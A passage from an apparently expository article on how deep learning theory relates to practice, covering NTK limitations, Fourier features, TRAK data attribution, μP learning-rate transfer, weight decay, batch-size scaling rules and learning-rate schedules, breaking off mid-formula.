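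Comparing accuracy at only one dataset size can miss a difference that grows with more data. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran therefore measured how quickly test error falls as the training set grows in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022). They trained a convolutional network and its kernels to tell dogs from horses in the same large set of synthetic but realistic images. In each case, the error fell roughly as a power of the number of examples. The last column is calculated from the exponents.

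| Model | Exponent | Extra data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.307 | 10 times |
| Infinite-width NTK | 0.213 | 26 times |
| NTK of the finite network at initialization | 0.185 | 42 times |

Someone who used the kernel to plan data collection would therefore greatly overestimate how much data the network needs. The network kept its advantage when the experimenters changed the learning rate within the usual range, removed momentum or trained to convergence. They tested only two-class image tasks and don't claim that the result holds for every dataset.

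With 4,000 training examples, the network's error first fell as the network was widened, then rose towards the error of the infinite-width kernel. The equivalence theorem applies when the width is much larger than the number of training examples, but in practice the width is usually much smaller.

Vyas and colleagues also extracted the kernel at different stages of training and used each version to fit the data from scratch. Later versions did better, and the improvement continued through most of training. A theory that assumes a fixed kernel leaves out this change.

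The formula for learnability shows why a fixed kernel can need so much data. Suppose that inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in 100 dimensions and the target is a cubic function of one unknown direction. The NTK of a fully connected network treats all directions alike, so the roughly 170,000 independent cubic components have the same eigenvalue and therefore the same learnability. Learnabilities can sum to no more than the number of training examples, so with 17,000 examples each component's is at most 10%. A network that learns features can search for the one relevant direction, which takes only 100 numbers to describe. Simon and colleagues cite proofs that networks can learn targets of this kind from fewer examples than kernel methods need.

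### Fourier features

A network can store a photograph by taking a position (*x*, *y*) as input and learning the colour there, but ordinary networks trained this way produce blurred pictures. Matthew Tancik and his co-authors explained the blur with the NTK in June 2020. For low-dimensional inputs such as these coordinates, the kernel's eigenvalues fall quickly as patterns become finer, so the network would take impractically long to learn sharp detail.

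Their remedy was to replace the coordinates **v** with sines and cosines of many random combinations of them:

$$\gamma(\mathbf{v}) = \big(\cos(2\pi B\mathbf{v}),\; \sin(2\pi B\mathbf{v})\big)$$

The entries of the matrix *B* are random Gaussian numbers, and their spread controls how quickly the kernel falls with distance. If the spread is too small, the picture stays blurred. If it is too large, the network fits the training points but produces noise between them.

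The kernel theory came before this version of the method, but the basic trick was already in use. In March 2020, several of the same researchers introduced NeRF, a network that reconstructs a three-dimensional scene from photographs, and found that feeding it sines and cosines of the coordinates made the images much sharper. The theory explained why this worked and suggested random frequencies with an adjustable spread, though users must still find a good spread by trial. Faster methods for reconstructing scenes have since replaced much of NeRF's original design, including its fixed sines and cosines. Fourier features are still common in networks that represent images, physical fields and other functions of position or time.

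### Data attribution

Data attribution is the task of finding which training examples caused a particular output. The direct method is to remove examples and retrain the model, but this takes far too much computation for large models. In 2023 Sung Min Park and four co-authors introduced a method that needs less computation, called TRAK, whose name refers to a "randomly-projected after kernel". It takes a trained network, computes the gradient of its output for each example, and compresses these gradients with a random projection. It then treats the network as a linear model with the compressed gradients as features, so a simple formula can estimate the effect of removing an example. Averaging over several trained networks makes the estimates more reliable.

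TRAK, which estimates the influence of individual data points on a model, is the clearest case in which the kernel theory preceded a method and helped shape it. Statisticians had estimated such influence for decades, but TRAK took its linear model from work on the NTK. It uses the kernel at the end of training, so it does not require the kernel to have stayed constant since initialization. Park and his co-authors checked the estimates by training networks on random subsets of the data. With a handful of trained models, TRAK matched methods that require thousands. In 2026, Simon and colleagues still included NTK-based data attribution among the practical uses of theory, and researchers commonly compare newer attribution methods with TRAK. Its users are mostly people who study models and datasets, and it doesn't help engineers decide how to train a network.

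### Fine-tuning language models

Fine-tuning means training a pretrained language model a little further on a specific task. A linear theory could plausibly describe fine-tuning because the model already has useful features and its weights may need to change only slightly. Sadhika Malladi and colleagues tested this in 2022 on 14 language tasks with few training examples. When they phrased a task as filling in a missing word, much as in the model's original training, fine-tuning often behaved like kernel regression with the NTK of the pretrained model, though not on every task. Simon and colleagues cite this work and a later study as evidence that fine-tuning is close to linear.

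Fine-tuning was standard practice well before these experiments, so it did not come from the theory. Malladi and colleagues also used the kernel to suggest why training a small number of extra parameters is often enough, but LoRA, the best-known method of that kind, had already appeared in 2021. Both explanations are therefore retrodictions. Engineers generally fine-tune by ordinary gradient descent, which does not require computing a kernel.

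## Setting learning rates for large models from small ones

When OpenAI trained the GPT-3 language models in 2020, it used a learning rate of 0.0006 for the smallest, which was 768 neurons wide, and 0.00006 for the largest, which was 12,288 neurons wide. Engineers had learned by trial that wider models need smaller learning rates, but they had no reliable rule for how much smaller, and searching at full size was too expensive. The maximal update parameterization (μP) is a set of rules for scaling initial weights and learning rates with width, so that settings tuned on a small model also work for a large one. It came from the study of infinitely wide networks that learn features, which the networks in NTK theory do not. *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory* calls μP perhaps the clearest application of modern deep learning theory.

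### Signals in random networks

Some of the mathematics behind μP comes from research on untrained networks. In 2016 Ben Poole, Samuel Schoenholz and others at Google Brain studied how an input changes as it passes through many layers with random weights.

Take layers of *n* neurons of the max(0, ·) kind, whose weights are random with variance *s*/*n*. When *n* is large, the inputs to the neurons in a layer are approximately Gaussian, so their average square *q* describes them all. Half of the neurons are off, which gives

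$$q_{\text{next layer}} = \frac{s}{2}\, q$$

Over 50 layers, the typical size of the signal shrinks by a factor of about 34 million when *s* = 1, grows by a factor of about 25,000 when *s* = 3, and stays the same when *s* = 2. Kaiming He and three co-authors had already derived *s* = 2 in 2015, and engineers were using it.

The Google Brain group extended the calculation to other activation functions and to pairs of inputs. In networks with smooth, S-shaped neurons, small weights make all inputs look alike after enough layers, and large weights make nearly identical inputs look unrelated. Schoenholz and three co-authors calculated how many layers a signal can pass through before it is lost, and predicted that a network can be trained only if its depth is at most a few times that number. Their results on MNIST matched this prediction. In 2018 Lechao Xiao and colleagues used the theory to train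 a plain convolutional network with 10,000 layers. Few engineers needed this, because normalization and residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, had already made deep networks trainable.

### An infinite width at which features change

Signal propagation describes only the start of training. In 2018 four groups of theorists followed training itself in the mean-field limit described earlier, in which a network with one hidden layer of *m* neurons has a factor of 1/*m* in front. The output of such a network is an average over its neurons, so in the limit it depends only on how the neurons' weights are distributed:

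$$f(x) = \int a \max(0,\, w x)\; d\rho(a, w)$$

Here ρ is the distribution of the weights (*a*, *w*) across the neurons. The limit takes its name from a method in physics that replaces the many forces on a particle with their average. Each neuron's weights change in response to the whole population of neurons rather than to any particular one, and ρ changes smoothly and predictably during training. If the learning rate grows in proportion to *m*, the neurons learn features at any width.

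For some years, researchers did not know how to extend this limit to deeper networks. Greg Yang, a Microsoft researcher who had worked with Schoenholz on signal propagation, developed a general method called Tensor Programs. It represents a neural computation as a sequence of matrix multiplications and functions applied to each neuron separately. A theorem then gives the distribution of the neurons' values at every stage as the width goes to infinity. The sequence can include all the steps of training, as long as the number of steps stays fixed as the width grows.

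Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, used this method to classify the possible limits. For each layer *l* of a network of width *n*, they wrote

$$W^l = n^{-a_l}\, w^l, \qquad w^l \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\, n^{-2b_l}), \qquad \text{learning rate} = \eta\, n^{-c}$$

where training adjusts the numbers in *w*ˡ. The exponents *a*, *b* and *c* determine how a network changes as it gets wider. Some choices make training blow up, and others leave the output unchanged however long training lasts. Yang and Hu proved that every remaining choice leads either to feature learning or to a kernel model, and never to both. The NTK scaling gives a kernel model. So do the default settings of software such as PyTorch, once the learning rate is small enough to prevent a blow-up. μP is the choice in which every layer changes as much as it can without blowing up, and with one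 hidden layer it is equivalent to the mean-field limit.

Yang and Hu tested the classification's predictions on finite networks. In networks with two hidden layers trained on CIFAR-10, the largest learning rate that worked fell as 1/width with the default settings but stayed constant with μP. They also computed the infinite-width limits for a task of learning word meanings from text. The representations of American cities and states formed separate groups in the μP limit but were mixed at random in the kernel limit. The μP limit also did better on word analogies than the kernel limit or any of the finite networks.

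### Why wider layers need smaller steps

A small linear network is enough to derive the rule that matters most in practice. The network takes one number ξ and has two hidden layers, each with *n* neurons:

$$x_j = u_j\,\xi, \qquad h_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} W_{ij}\, x_j, \qquad f = \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\, h_i$$

Suppose the values *x*ⱼ have a typical size of 1. The weights *W*ᵢⱼ start as random numbers with variance 1/*n*, so each *h*ᵢ is a sum of *n* terms of typical size 1/√*n* with random signs. The terms mostly cancel, so the sum has a typical size of 1 at any width.

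Adam, the optimizer behind most language models, divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size. On the first step only the sign of the gradient is left, so every weight moves by exactly η. The slope of the loss with respect to *W*ᵢⱼ is *g v*ᵢ *x*ⱼ, where *g* is its slope with respect to the output. The step therefore changes *h*ᵢ by

$$\Delta h_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \Delta W_{ij}\, x_j = -\eta\, \operatorname{sign}(g v_i) \sum_{j=1}^{n} |x_j| \;\approx\; -\eta\, n\, \operatorname{sign}(g v_i)$$

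Each weight's update depends on the sign of its input, so the *n* contributions to the change in *h*ᵢ no longer have random signs, and they add up instead of cancelling. The learning rate therefore has to shrink as 1/*n* to keep that change the same at every width.

| Width | Learning rate | Change in *h*ᵢ after one step |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.01 | 2.56 |
| 4,096 | 0.01 | 40.96 |
| 4,096 | 0.000625 | 2.56 |

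If 0.01 is the best learning rate at width 256, the rule gives 0.000625 at width 4,096.

The input layer's learning rate, however, should stay the same as the network gets wider. Each *x*ⱼ depends on a single input weight, so the effects of weight updates in that layer don't add up across the width. If its learning rate also shrank as 1/*n*, a very wide language model would hardly learn its word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words.

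The output layer needs a further change. The shifts in *h*ᵢ follow the signs of *v*ᵢ, so together they change the output in proportion to the sum of all the |*v*ᵢ|. With the usual initial variance of 1/*n*, that sum is about √*n*, or 16 at width 256 and 64 at width 4,096. A variance of 1/*n*² keeps it near 1. The full set of rules for Adam is short:

| Weights | Initial variance, standard | Initial variance, μP | Learning rate, standard | Learning rate, μP |
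|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the inputs | Constant | Constant | Constant | Constant |
| Between hidden layers | 1/*n* | 1/*n* | Constant | 1/*n* |
| To the outputs | 1/*n* | 1/*n*² | Constant | 1/*n* |

Transformers also need a change to their attention scores, which measure how relevant one token is to another. Engineers usually divide each score, a sum of *d* products, by √*d*. μP divides by *d* instead, because training aligns the two lists of numbers being multiplied.

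These exponents depend on the optimizer. With stochastic gradient descent, the learning rate for weights between hidden layers stays constant as the network widens, because the gradients shrink.

### Tuning a large model through a small one

If every layer changes at the same speed at all widths, the best hyperparameters might also stay the same across widths. Yang, Hu and colleagues proposed and tested this idea in *Tuning Large Neural Networks via Zero-Shot Hyperparameter Transfer* (2021). Their collaborators included researchers at OpenAI, and according to Microsoft's *µTransfer*, they aimed to tune networks too expensive to train more than once. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) gives a fuller account and extends μP from stochastic gradient descent to Adam.

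With standard settings, the best learning rate for a network with two hidden layers trained on CIFAR-10 shifted by about a factor of ten between widths 256 and 8,192. With μP, it hardly changed between widths 128 and 8,192. In small transformers using μP, the best initialization scale, output multiplier and learning-rate schedule were also fairly stable as the width changed.

For realistic tasks, the group searched for good settings on a small model and copied them to a large one without further tuning.

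| Task | Small model | Large model | Result with copied settings | Result for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–English translation (BLEU score, higher is better) | 4 million parameters | 40 million | 35.33 | 35.00, tuning the large model directly |
| BERT-large (test loss) | 13 million | 350 million | 1.683 | 1.731, established settings |
| GPT-3 6.7B (validation loss) | 40 million | 6.7 billion | 1.98 | 2.03, original settings |

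The two translation results are medians over 25 repetitions of the whole search. With the same amount of computation, the group could try 64 combinations of settings on the small model, compared with 5 on the large one. When the group copied settings between standard translation or BERT models without μP, training diverged.

The GPT-3 experiment is the most important because it was close to the size of models that companies were then selling. The small model had a width of 256 and the large one a width of 4,096. The search took 467 runs of the small model, 350 on 4 billion tokens and 117 on 16 billion, while the large model trained on 300 billion. Computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so the search cost

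$$\frac{0.04 \times (350 \times 4 + 117 \times 16)}{6.7 \times 300} \approx 7\%$$

of the final run, with parameters and tokens both in billions. The resulting model performed about as well as the original GPT-3 model with 13 billion parameters.

Some of the improvement from 2.03 to 1.98 may come from other differences between the μP model and the retrained baseline. The baseline used an older form of attention by mistake. The μP model had a different learning-rate schedule, and it diverged repeatedly in 16-bit arithmetic, so the group trained it in 32-bit. Still, the experiment showed that settings found on a model 168 times smaller could produce a good large model at the first attempt, apart from the divergence in 16-bit.

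μP passes the tests of timing and fitted constants well. The rules for stochastic gradient descent date from November 2020, a year before the transfer results, and the exponents come from a derivation rather than a fit. The idea that larger models need smaller learning rates was already familiar, but the different rule for each layer was new. Theory doesn't supply the learning rate itself, which is why somebody still has to tune the small model.

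Some settings, such as dropout and weight decay, do not transfer because their best values depend on the amount of data, which μP does not account for. The small model must also be wide enough, with a width of at least about 256 in the language-model experiments.

Copying settings from a large model to a small one also helped researchers find faults. When a 6-billion-parameter language model repeatedly became unstable during training, researchers copied its settings to a 100-million-parameter model, which failed in the same way. They then fixed the problem by retuning the small model.

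### Which developers adopted it

Several developers of large language models have used μP or a variant. *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) disputes the usual explanation of why μP works but still calls it a cornerstone of efficient training at scale. Its examples include Cerebras-GPT, MiniCPM, Falcon-H1 and Cohere's Command A. MiniCPM's developers reported in 2024 that the best base learning rate stayed near 0.01 as they scaled small test models up more than tenfold, and that the same rate was still best at 2.1 billion parameters.

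There is weaker evidence that developers of the most widely used commercial models set learning rates from small models. Configuration files for Grok-2 suggest that xAI used μP. OpenAI's GPT-4 report cites the 2021 transfer paper, but this does not prove that OpenAI used the method. Meta said it set the learning rates and initial scales of each layer in Llama 4 with an internal technique called MetaP, but it did not publish the details.

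Some developers don't use μP and instead train many small models, fit a power law to their best learning rates and extrapolate to larger models. DeepSeek did this for its first large language model, fitting the learning rate as a function of the computing budget. This method is empirical and does not rely on infinite-width theory. Even so, μP has a much better record of use than generalization bounds or the NTK, since developers have cited it as a reason for training large models differently.

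### Depth

Large models are usually deeper as well as wider than small ones, but the original theory covers only width. In the 2022 experiments, the best initialization scale did not transfer well across depth, and in one common type of transformer, transfer across depth was generally unreliable.

The same contrast between sums that cancel and sums that align applies to depth. In a residual network, each of *L* blocks adds its output to a running total. At initialization the blocks are random and their outputs partly cancel, so multiplying each output by 1/√*L* keeps the total stable. Training changes all the blocks to reduce the same loss, so their changes add up. With the factor 1/√*L*, the change within each block must therefore shrink as the network gets deeper, and the blocks become lazy. A factor of 1/*L* lets every block keep learning features.

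Theorists have studied both factors since 2023. Nolan Dey and colleagues compared them in transformers in 2025 and favoured 1/*L*, which they used in a set of rules called CompleteP. They reported that settings transferred across depth under CompleteP, and that models reached the same loss with 12% to 34% less computation than with earlier methods. Simon and colleagues, however, note that the two factors lead transformers to qualitatively different solutions, and think it is not yet clear which limit is more important to study.

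### More data

The derivation of μP does not cover how the learning rate should change when a model trains for longer. The GPT-3 experiment relied on the assumption that settings found with 4 or 16 billion tokens would still work with 300 billion, and the only check was that the two shorter searches agreed. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training*, point out that μP does not directly cover transfer to larger datasets.

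The usual alternative is to fit a power law to smaller runs. Researchers tested this method by training models with 22 million to 707 million parameters on 5 to 100 billion tokens and finding the best learning rate at each size. At larger scales, the best rate was higher than the power law predicted. In one test, they predicted the best rate for training the largest model on 100 billion tokens from shorter runs that together used 13% as much computation. The predicted rate was too low, and training with it would have taken about 17% more computation to reach the same loss as training with the best rate.

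Normalization layers make a transformer largely insensitive to the overall size of its weights, so the effect of a step depends on how far it turns them, which is the effective learning rate. Fitting the power law to this rate nearly eliminated the error, reducing the penalty in the same test to 1.2%. At low learning rates, the size of the weights takes longer to settle, and a somewhat higher rate shortens that phase. These experiments did not use μP, but they suggest that a rule based only on the nominal learning rate will miss part of what happens in a long run.

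### What weight decay does

The most serious challenge to μP also centers on the size of the weights. In the toy network, a layer's random weights produce sums whose terms partly cancel, while an update produces sums whose terms align. An update therefore affects the layer's output √*n* times as much as existing weights of the same size. For a network 16 times as wide, μP compensates by making each update a quarter as large relative to the weights.

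Kosson and colleagues measured this advantage while training language models based on Meta's LLaMA design. At the start of training it depended on width as predicted, but it soon fell to about 1 at every width. After that, updates should be the same proportion of the weights in wide and narrow models, so the reduction that μP prescribes for wider models is wrong.

One reason is that real batches are large. The derivation considers how an update affects the example that produced it, but an update combines many examples, and each one also changes the outputs for the others. If the examples are unrelated, these changes are about √(*B*/*n*) times as large as an example's effect on itself, where *B* is the number of tokens in a batch and *n* is the width. The experiments used about a million tokens per batch, so at a width of 2,048 the ratio is about 23, and the changes from other examples far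 outweigh the aligned part of the update. Early in training, the examples mostly push in the same direction, so the assumption behind μP holds for a while.

Learning rates nevertheless transfer, and Kosson and colleagues attribute this mainly to weight decay. AdamW, the usual version of Adam with weight decay, shrinks each weight by a fraction ηλ at every step, where λ is the decay setting. The weights eventually reach a size at which this shrinkage balances the growth from updates, and then

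$$\frac{\text{size of an update}}{\text{size of the weights}} \;\propto\; \sqrt{\eta\lambda}$$

When the width grows by a factor of 16, μP lowers a learning rate η of 0.01 to 0.000625. If the weight decay λ stays at 0.1, the relative updates eventually become a quarter as large, which is the intended effect of μP. Many practitioners instead use independent weight decay, which raises λ to 1.6 and so keeps ηλ at 0.001 and the relative updates unchanged. Several groups had already found by experiment that learning rates transfer well only with this method. Kosson and colleagues confirmed this in models with up to a billion parameters and pointed out that the method cancels μP's recommended scaling.

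Kosson and colleagues argue that, with independent weight decay, the remaining effect of μP resembles warmup, the common practice of raising the learning rate gradually over the first part of training. When they replaced the μP scaling with a steeper, exponential warmup, learning rates still transferred well, although the schedule could need tuning and was less stable at high rates. An ordinary linear warmup was not enough, even when it lasted half the run.

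The findings weaken the explanation for μP more than the case for using it. Kosson and colleagues still consider μP with independent weight decay a perfectly practical choice. But experimenters found that combination by trying it, without a prediction from the theory, so the success of current recipes is only partly due to the theory. The strongest evidence is for AdamW, and other optimizers may behave differently.

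### Would simpler reasoning have been enough?

The toy derivation uses only two facts, that *n* terms with random signs add up to about √*n* and that *n* aligned terms add up to about *n*. *Tensor Programs V* also derives the rules this way in an appendix for practitioners. In 2023 Yang, James Simon and Jeremy Bernstein recovered μP from a single condition on the spectral norms of the weights and their updates. These simpler derivations raise the question of whether the theory of infinite-width limits was needed.

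Experiments have also shown that parts of μP are optional. In 2024, Katie Everett and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained tens of thousands of models, the largest with 26.8 billion parameters. They found that learning rates also transfer with standard initialization if each layer's learning rate is scaled suitably, and that this approach did better than μP. Kosson and colleagues use this approach in their experiments, without μP's special treatment of outputs and attention.

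But these simpler versions came after 2020, and they keep the idea that the learning rate should depend on width differently in each layer. Earlier attempts without the theory did less well. In 2019, Daniel Park and colleagues looked for an empirical rule relating width to the best ratio of learning rate to batch size, but their rule broke down in networks with normalization layers. For GPT-3, OpenAI lowered the learning rate tenfold as the width grew by a factor of 16, which was the right direction, but used one rate for all the layers. The simple argument is easy to find once the goal is to make every layer change by the same amount at any width, and that goal came from the study of limits.

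Google trained its T5 models, from 220 million to 11 billion parameters, with one set of hyperparameters. *Tensor Programs V* suggests that this worked partly because the optimizer, Adafactor, scales each update to the size of the weights, which makes steps smaller in wider layers. This explanation came after the result, and Adafactor's steps shrink with width *n* only as 1/√*n*, rather than as the 1/*n* that the theory prescribes.

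### Why a small model is a good guide

Transfer saves money only if the best learning rate stabilizes at a small width while the loss keeps improving well beyond that width, since there would otherwise be no reason to train the large model. *Tensor Programs V* found this pattern in experiments but left the reason for it an open question.

*A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (Soufiane Hayou, 2025) proves that in linear networks with many layers, the best learning rate under μP approaches a constant above zero as width grows. This does not hold under the standard and NTK scalings. Earlier arguments for transfer were heuristic, and the proof came four years after the experiments on transfer. Convergence alone does not make a small model useful for setting a large model's learning rate, since the best rate could converge too slowly with width.

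Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, worked out how fast the best hyperparameters must converge as width grows for transfer to beat tuning the final model directly. Let *a*ₙ be the gap between the best loss at width *n* and the best loss at infinite width, and let *b*ₙ be the corresponding gap between the best hyperparameters. Near its minimum, the loss is roughly quadratic in the hyperparameters, so using the settings from width *n* on a very wide model raises its loss by about *b*ₙ². They proved that, for large amounts of compute, transfer is better exactly when *b*ₙ² shrinks faster than *a*ₙ.

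Suppose that the loss gap *a*ₙ shrinks as 1/*n*, so that making the small model 16 times as wide reduces the gap by a factor of 16. If *b*ₙ shrinks as 1/√*n*, the extra loss from copying the small model's settings also falls by a factor of 16, and transfer has no advantage in the long run. If *b*ₙ shrinks as 1/*n*, the extra loss falls by a factor of 256.

μP does not guarantee the faster rate. Ghosh and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on an artificial task in which the label depends on a few directions in the input. The best learning rate shifted abruptly at a width of 8,192, and the value that had been best for narrower networks was clearly worse for wider ones. Someone who had tuned a small network and trusted μP would have chosen badly.

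To explain the better results in language models, Ghosh and colleagues split each layer's updates into the few directions that reduced the loss most and all the rest. In transformers of different widths trained with Adam, the few leading directions accounted for most of the improvement, and their contribution was almost the same at every width. The remaining directions contributed more in wider models, especially late in training. Based on these measurements, the researchers conjecture that the leading directions largely determine the best learning rate, so a small model can be used to find nearly the best rate for a large one, even though the large model gains more from the remaining directions.

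It may not hold for every optimizer. With Muon, a newer method that updates whole weight matrices at once, they found the improvement spread over many more directions, which could make learning-rate transfer less stable. Kosson and colleagues are more hopeful about such optimizers because an update's effect on a layer's output may stay steady throughout training, without weight decay or a long warmup.

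## Theories of batch size, learning-rate schedules and optimizers

μP relates the learning rate to a model's width. Engineers must also choose how many examples go into each step, how the learning rate should change during a run, and which update rule to apply. They found most of their recipes for these by experiment, and theorists explained them later, but some of the explanations led to new predictions that people could test.

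### The linear rule for batch size

A large batch lets many processors share the work of one step. Training a ResNet-50 image classifier on ImageNet with batches of 256 images took 29 hours on 8 processors. Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (2017), in *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, did it in one hour on 256 processors, with batches of 8,192 images and no loss of accuracy. They followed the linear scaling rule, which multiplies the learning rate by the same factor as the batch size.

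Their argument for the rule was informal. With a learning rate of η, *k* steps on small batches move the weights by η times the sum of *k* gradients, while one step on the combined batch moves them by the new learning rate times the average of those gradients. The results match if the new learning rate is *k*η and the gradient hardly changes over the *k* steps. The gradient changes quickly at the start of training, so they raised the learning rate gradually over the first five epochs. Accuracy fell rapidly beyond about 8,000 images per batch.

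Alex Krizhevsky had already used the rule in 2014, and a theoretical review by Léon Bottou and colleagues had shown that training under it should follow the same curve per example. The better-known derivation came in November 2017, five months after the ImageNet result, when Stanisław Jastrzębski and colleagues used a stochastic differential equation (SDE), which describes continuous motion with random jolts. If the gradient for a single example has variance Σ, the average over a batch of *B* examples has variance Σ/*B*. One step then adds η²Σ/*B* to the variance of the weights. Covering a stretch of training time *t* takes *t*/η steps, so the total is

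$$\frac{t}{\eta}\cdot\frac{\eta^2\,\Sigma}{B} = t\,\frac{\eta}{B}\,\Sigma$$

Only the ratio η/*B* matters, so multiplying both by the same factor leaves the motion unchanged.

Earlier that year, Elad Hoffer and two co-authors had derived a different rule by keeping the noise in a single step constant. This requires a fixed η²/*B*, so the learning rate should grow only as the square root of the batch size. They had not accounted for larger batches needing fewer steps to cover the same data. Malladi, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms*, note that people wrongly believed for a few years that theory justified the square-root rule for SGD. Both rules thus had plausible theoretical support, and experiments favoured the linear one.

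### The square-root rule for Adam

For Adam, the square-root rule does have a sound derivation. When noise dominates the gradient, the typical size that Adam divides by is roughly the noise level σ, which is proportional to 1/√*B*. If a weight's average gradient is *g*, then *k* steps change the weight by about

$$\frac{k\,\eta\, g}{\sigma} \ \text{ on average, with variance } \ k\,\eta^2$$

A batch four times as large halves σ and needs a quarter as many steps per epoch. Doubling η then keeps both quantities the same.

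Malladi and colleagues proved that, for small learning rates, an SDE approximates Adam and its simpler relative RMSprop. The equation also implies that the settings for Adam's running averages should change with batch size. If the batch grows fourfold, for example, a setting of 0.999 should become 0.996, so that the average still covers the same number of examples. When they used these rules to raise the batch size from 256 to 8,192 on CIFAR-10, performance changed by at most 3 percentage points. In larger tests, small-batch and large-batch models differed by at most 1.5 percentage points in accuracy on images and 0.5 in perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on text.

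Experimenters had already found a square-root rule for LAMB, a relative of Adam, by 2020, so the theory's basic rule was not a new prediction. Its adjustments to the averages were more specific. The theory applies only when noise dominates. Malladi and colleagues showed that no such equation exists when the noise is much smaller than the gradient, as it is with very large batches.

Later theorists have questioned how much the equation proves. *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024) warns that a rule can leave an SDE unchanged but alter its starting point, and so change the path of training. *Effective continuous equations for adaptive SGD* (2025) derives a family of possible rules and focuses on two limiting cases, only one of which agrees with the square-root rule. The paper treats that case as the relevant one for experiments because it agrees, so the square-root rule does not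 follow from the mathematics alone.

### The trade-off between steps and examples

Scaling rules give the learning rate for a chosen batch size, but not which batch size to choose. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, approached that problem by calculating how much a single noisy step improves the loss. Let *G* be the true gradient and *H* the Hessian, the table of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves. A step of size ε along a gradient estimated from *B* examples reduces the loss on average by

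$$\varepsilon |G|^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2\left(G^{\top}HG + \frac{\mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma)}{B}\right)$$

The best choice of ε gives an improvement of

$$\frac{\Delta L_{\max}}{1 + \mathcal{B}/B}, \qquad \mathcal{B} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma)}{G^{\top}HG}$$

where Δ*L*max is the improvement from a noiseless gradient and 𝓑 is the gradient noise scale. The best step size has the same form. It grows in proportion to *B* for small batches and levels off as *B* passes 𝓑, which gives a reason for the linear rule to fail eventually.

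If 𝓑 stays constant during training, the number of steps *S* and the number of examples *E* = *BS* needed to reach a given loss are

$$S = S_{\min}\left(1+\frac{\mathcal{B}}{B}\right), \qquad E = E_{\min}\left(1+\frac{B}{\mathcal{B}}\right)$$

where *E*min = 𝓑*S*min. Setting *B* = 𝓑 makes both brackets equal to 2. At this critical batch size, training therefore takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples.

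| Batch size | Steps, relative to minimum | Examples, relative to minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 𝓑/10 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 𝓑 | 2 | 2 |
| 10𝓑 | 1.1 | 11 |

Computing 𝓑 exactly takes a lot of compute, so McCandlish and colleagues mostly used the simpler ratio tr(Σ)/|*G*|², which equals 𝓑 if the loss curves equally in every direction. They called that assumption unrealistic, but the ratio still predicted the critical batch size to within about an order of magnitude, from 20 for a small image autoencoder to millions for agents that play the video game Dota 2. For the five-player version of Dota 2, they had only a lower limit on the measured value.

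The prediction required no fitted constants, and OpenAI used the noise scale when choosing batch sizes for GPT-3. But an order of magnitude is a wide margin for an engineer, because a tenfold error in the batch size could mean using five times as many examples as intended.

### Direct tests in language models

The margin was much worse in a later test on language models. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured the critical batch size of OLMo, a family of open models, without using the noise scale. They continued training from each of several checkpoints of a training run for 2 billion tokens at different batch sizes, adjusting the learning rate by the square-root rule. They defined the critical size as the largest that kept the loss within 0.01 of the loss at smaller batch sizes.

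For models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, the critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at about 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens. The noise scale underestimated it by several orders of magnitude, and for the larger model it didn't follow the same trend. The two papers' definitions of critical batch size differ somewhat, but not enough to explain the gap. One likely reason is that the derivation assumes plain SGD and equal curvature, while language models are trained with Adam.

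Merrill and colleagues then trained the smaller model with a batch size that doubled twice during the run. This run used 43% fewer steps than one with a constant small batch and reached a slightly lower final loss (2.543 against 2.549), although it did slightly worse on question-answering tasks. A constant large batch used 75% fewer steps and ended at a loss of 2.551, so exceeding the critical size early in training raised the final loss only slightly here.

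Engineers were already increasing the batch size during training. *Adaptive Batch Size Schedules for Distributed Training of Language Models* (2024) describes this as a widely adopted heuristic and gives Meta's Llama 3 405B as an example. Others choose a constant size from an empirical law. In 2024 Hanlin Zhang and colleagues found that the critical batch size depends mainly on the number of training tokens *D*, growing roughly as *D*^0.47. Their formula gives a batch of about 390,000 tokens for a run of 1 billion tokens and 4.1 million for a run of 152 billion. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) used this formula and subtracted 20% for safety.

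### A convex theory of schedules

Engineers also change the learning rate during training. For years most used the cosine schedule, which lowers the rate along half a cosine wave. A newer schedule, warmup-stable-decay (WSD), keeps the rate constant for most of the run and then lowers it to zero in a final cooldown. The loss drops sharply when the cooldown begins.

Gradient descent on |*x*| shows a similar drop in loss. The slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at the minimum, so with a constant step size of 0.1, gradient descent can end up jumping between 0.03 and −0.07. The average loss then stays at 0.05 until the step size is reduced. A large step size gets close to the minimum quickly, and the cooldown then removes the jumping.

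This function is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. The loss of a neural network is not convex, so theorems about convex functions shouldn't apply to it. Yet Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, found that a convex bound has nearly the same shape as the loss curves of language models, including the drop in the cooldown. Aaron Defazio and colleagues had proved the bound in 2023 for SGD with any schedule. It has the form

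$$\text{excess loss after } T \text{ steps} \;\le\; \frac{A}{\gamma} + \gamma\, C$$

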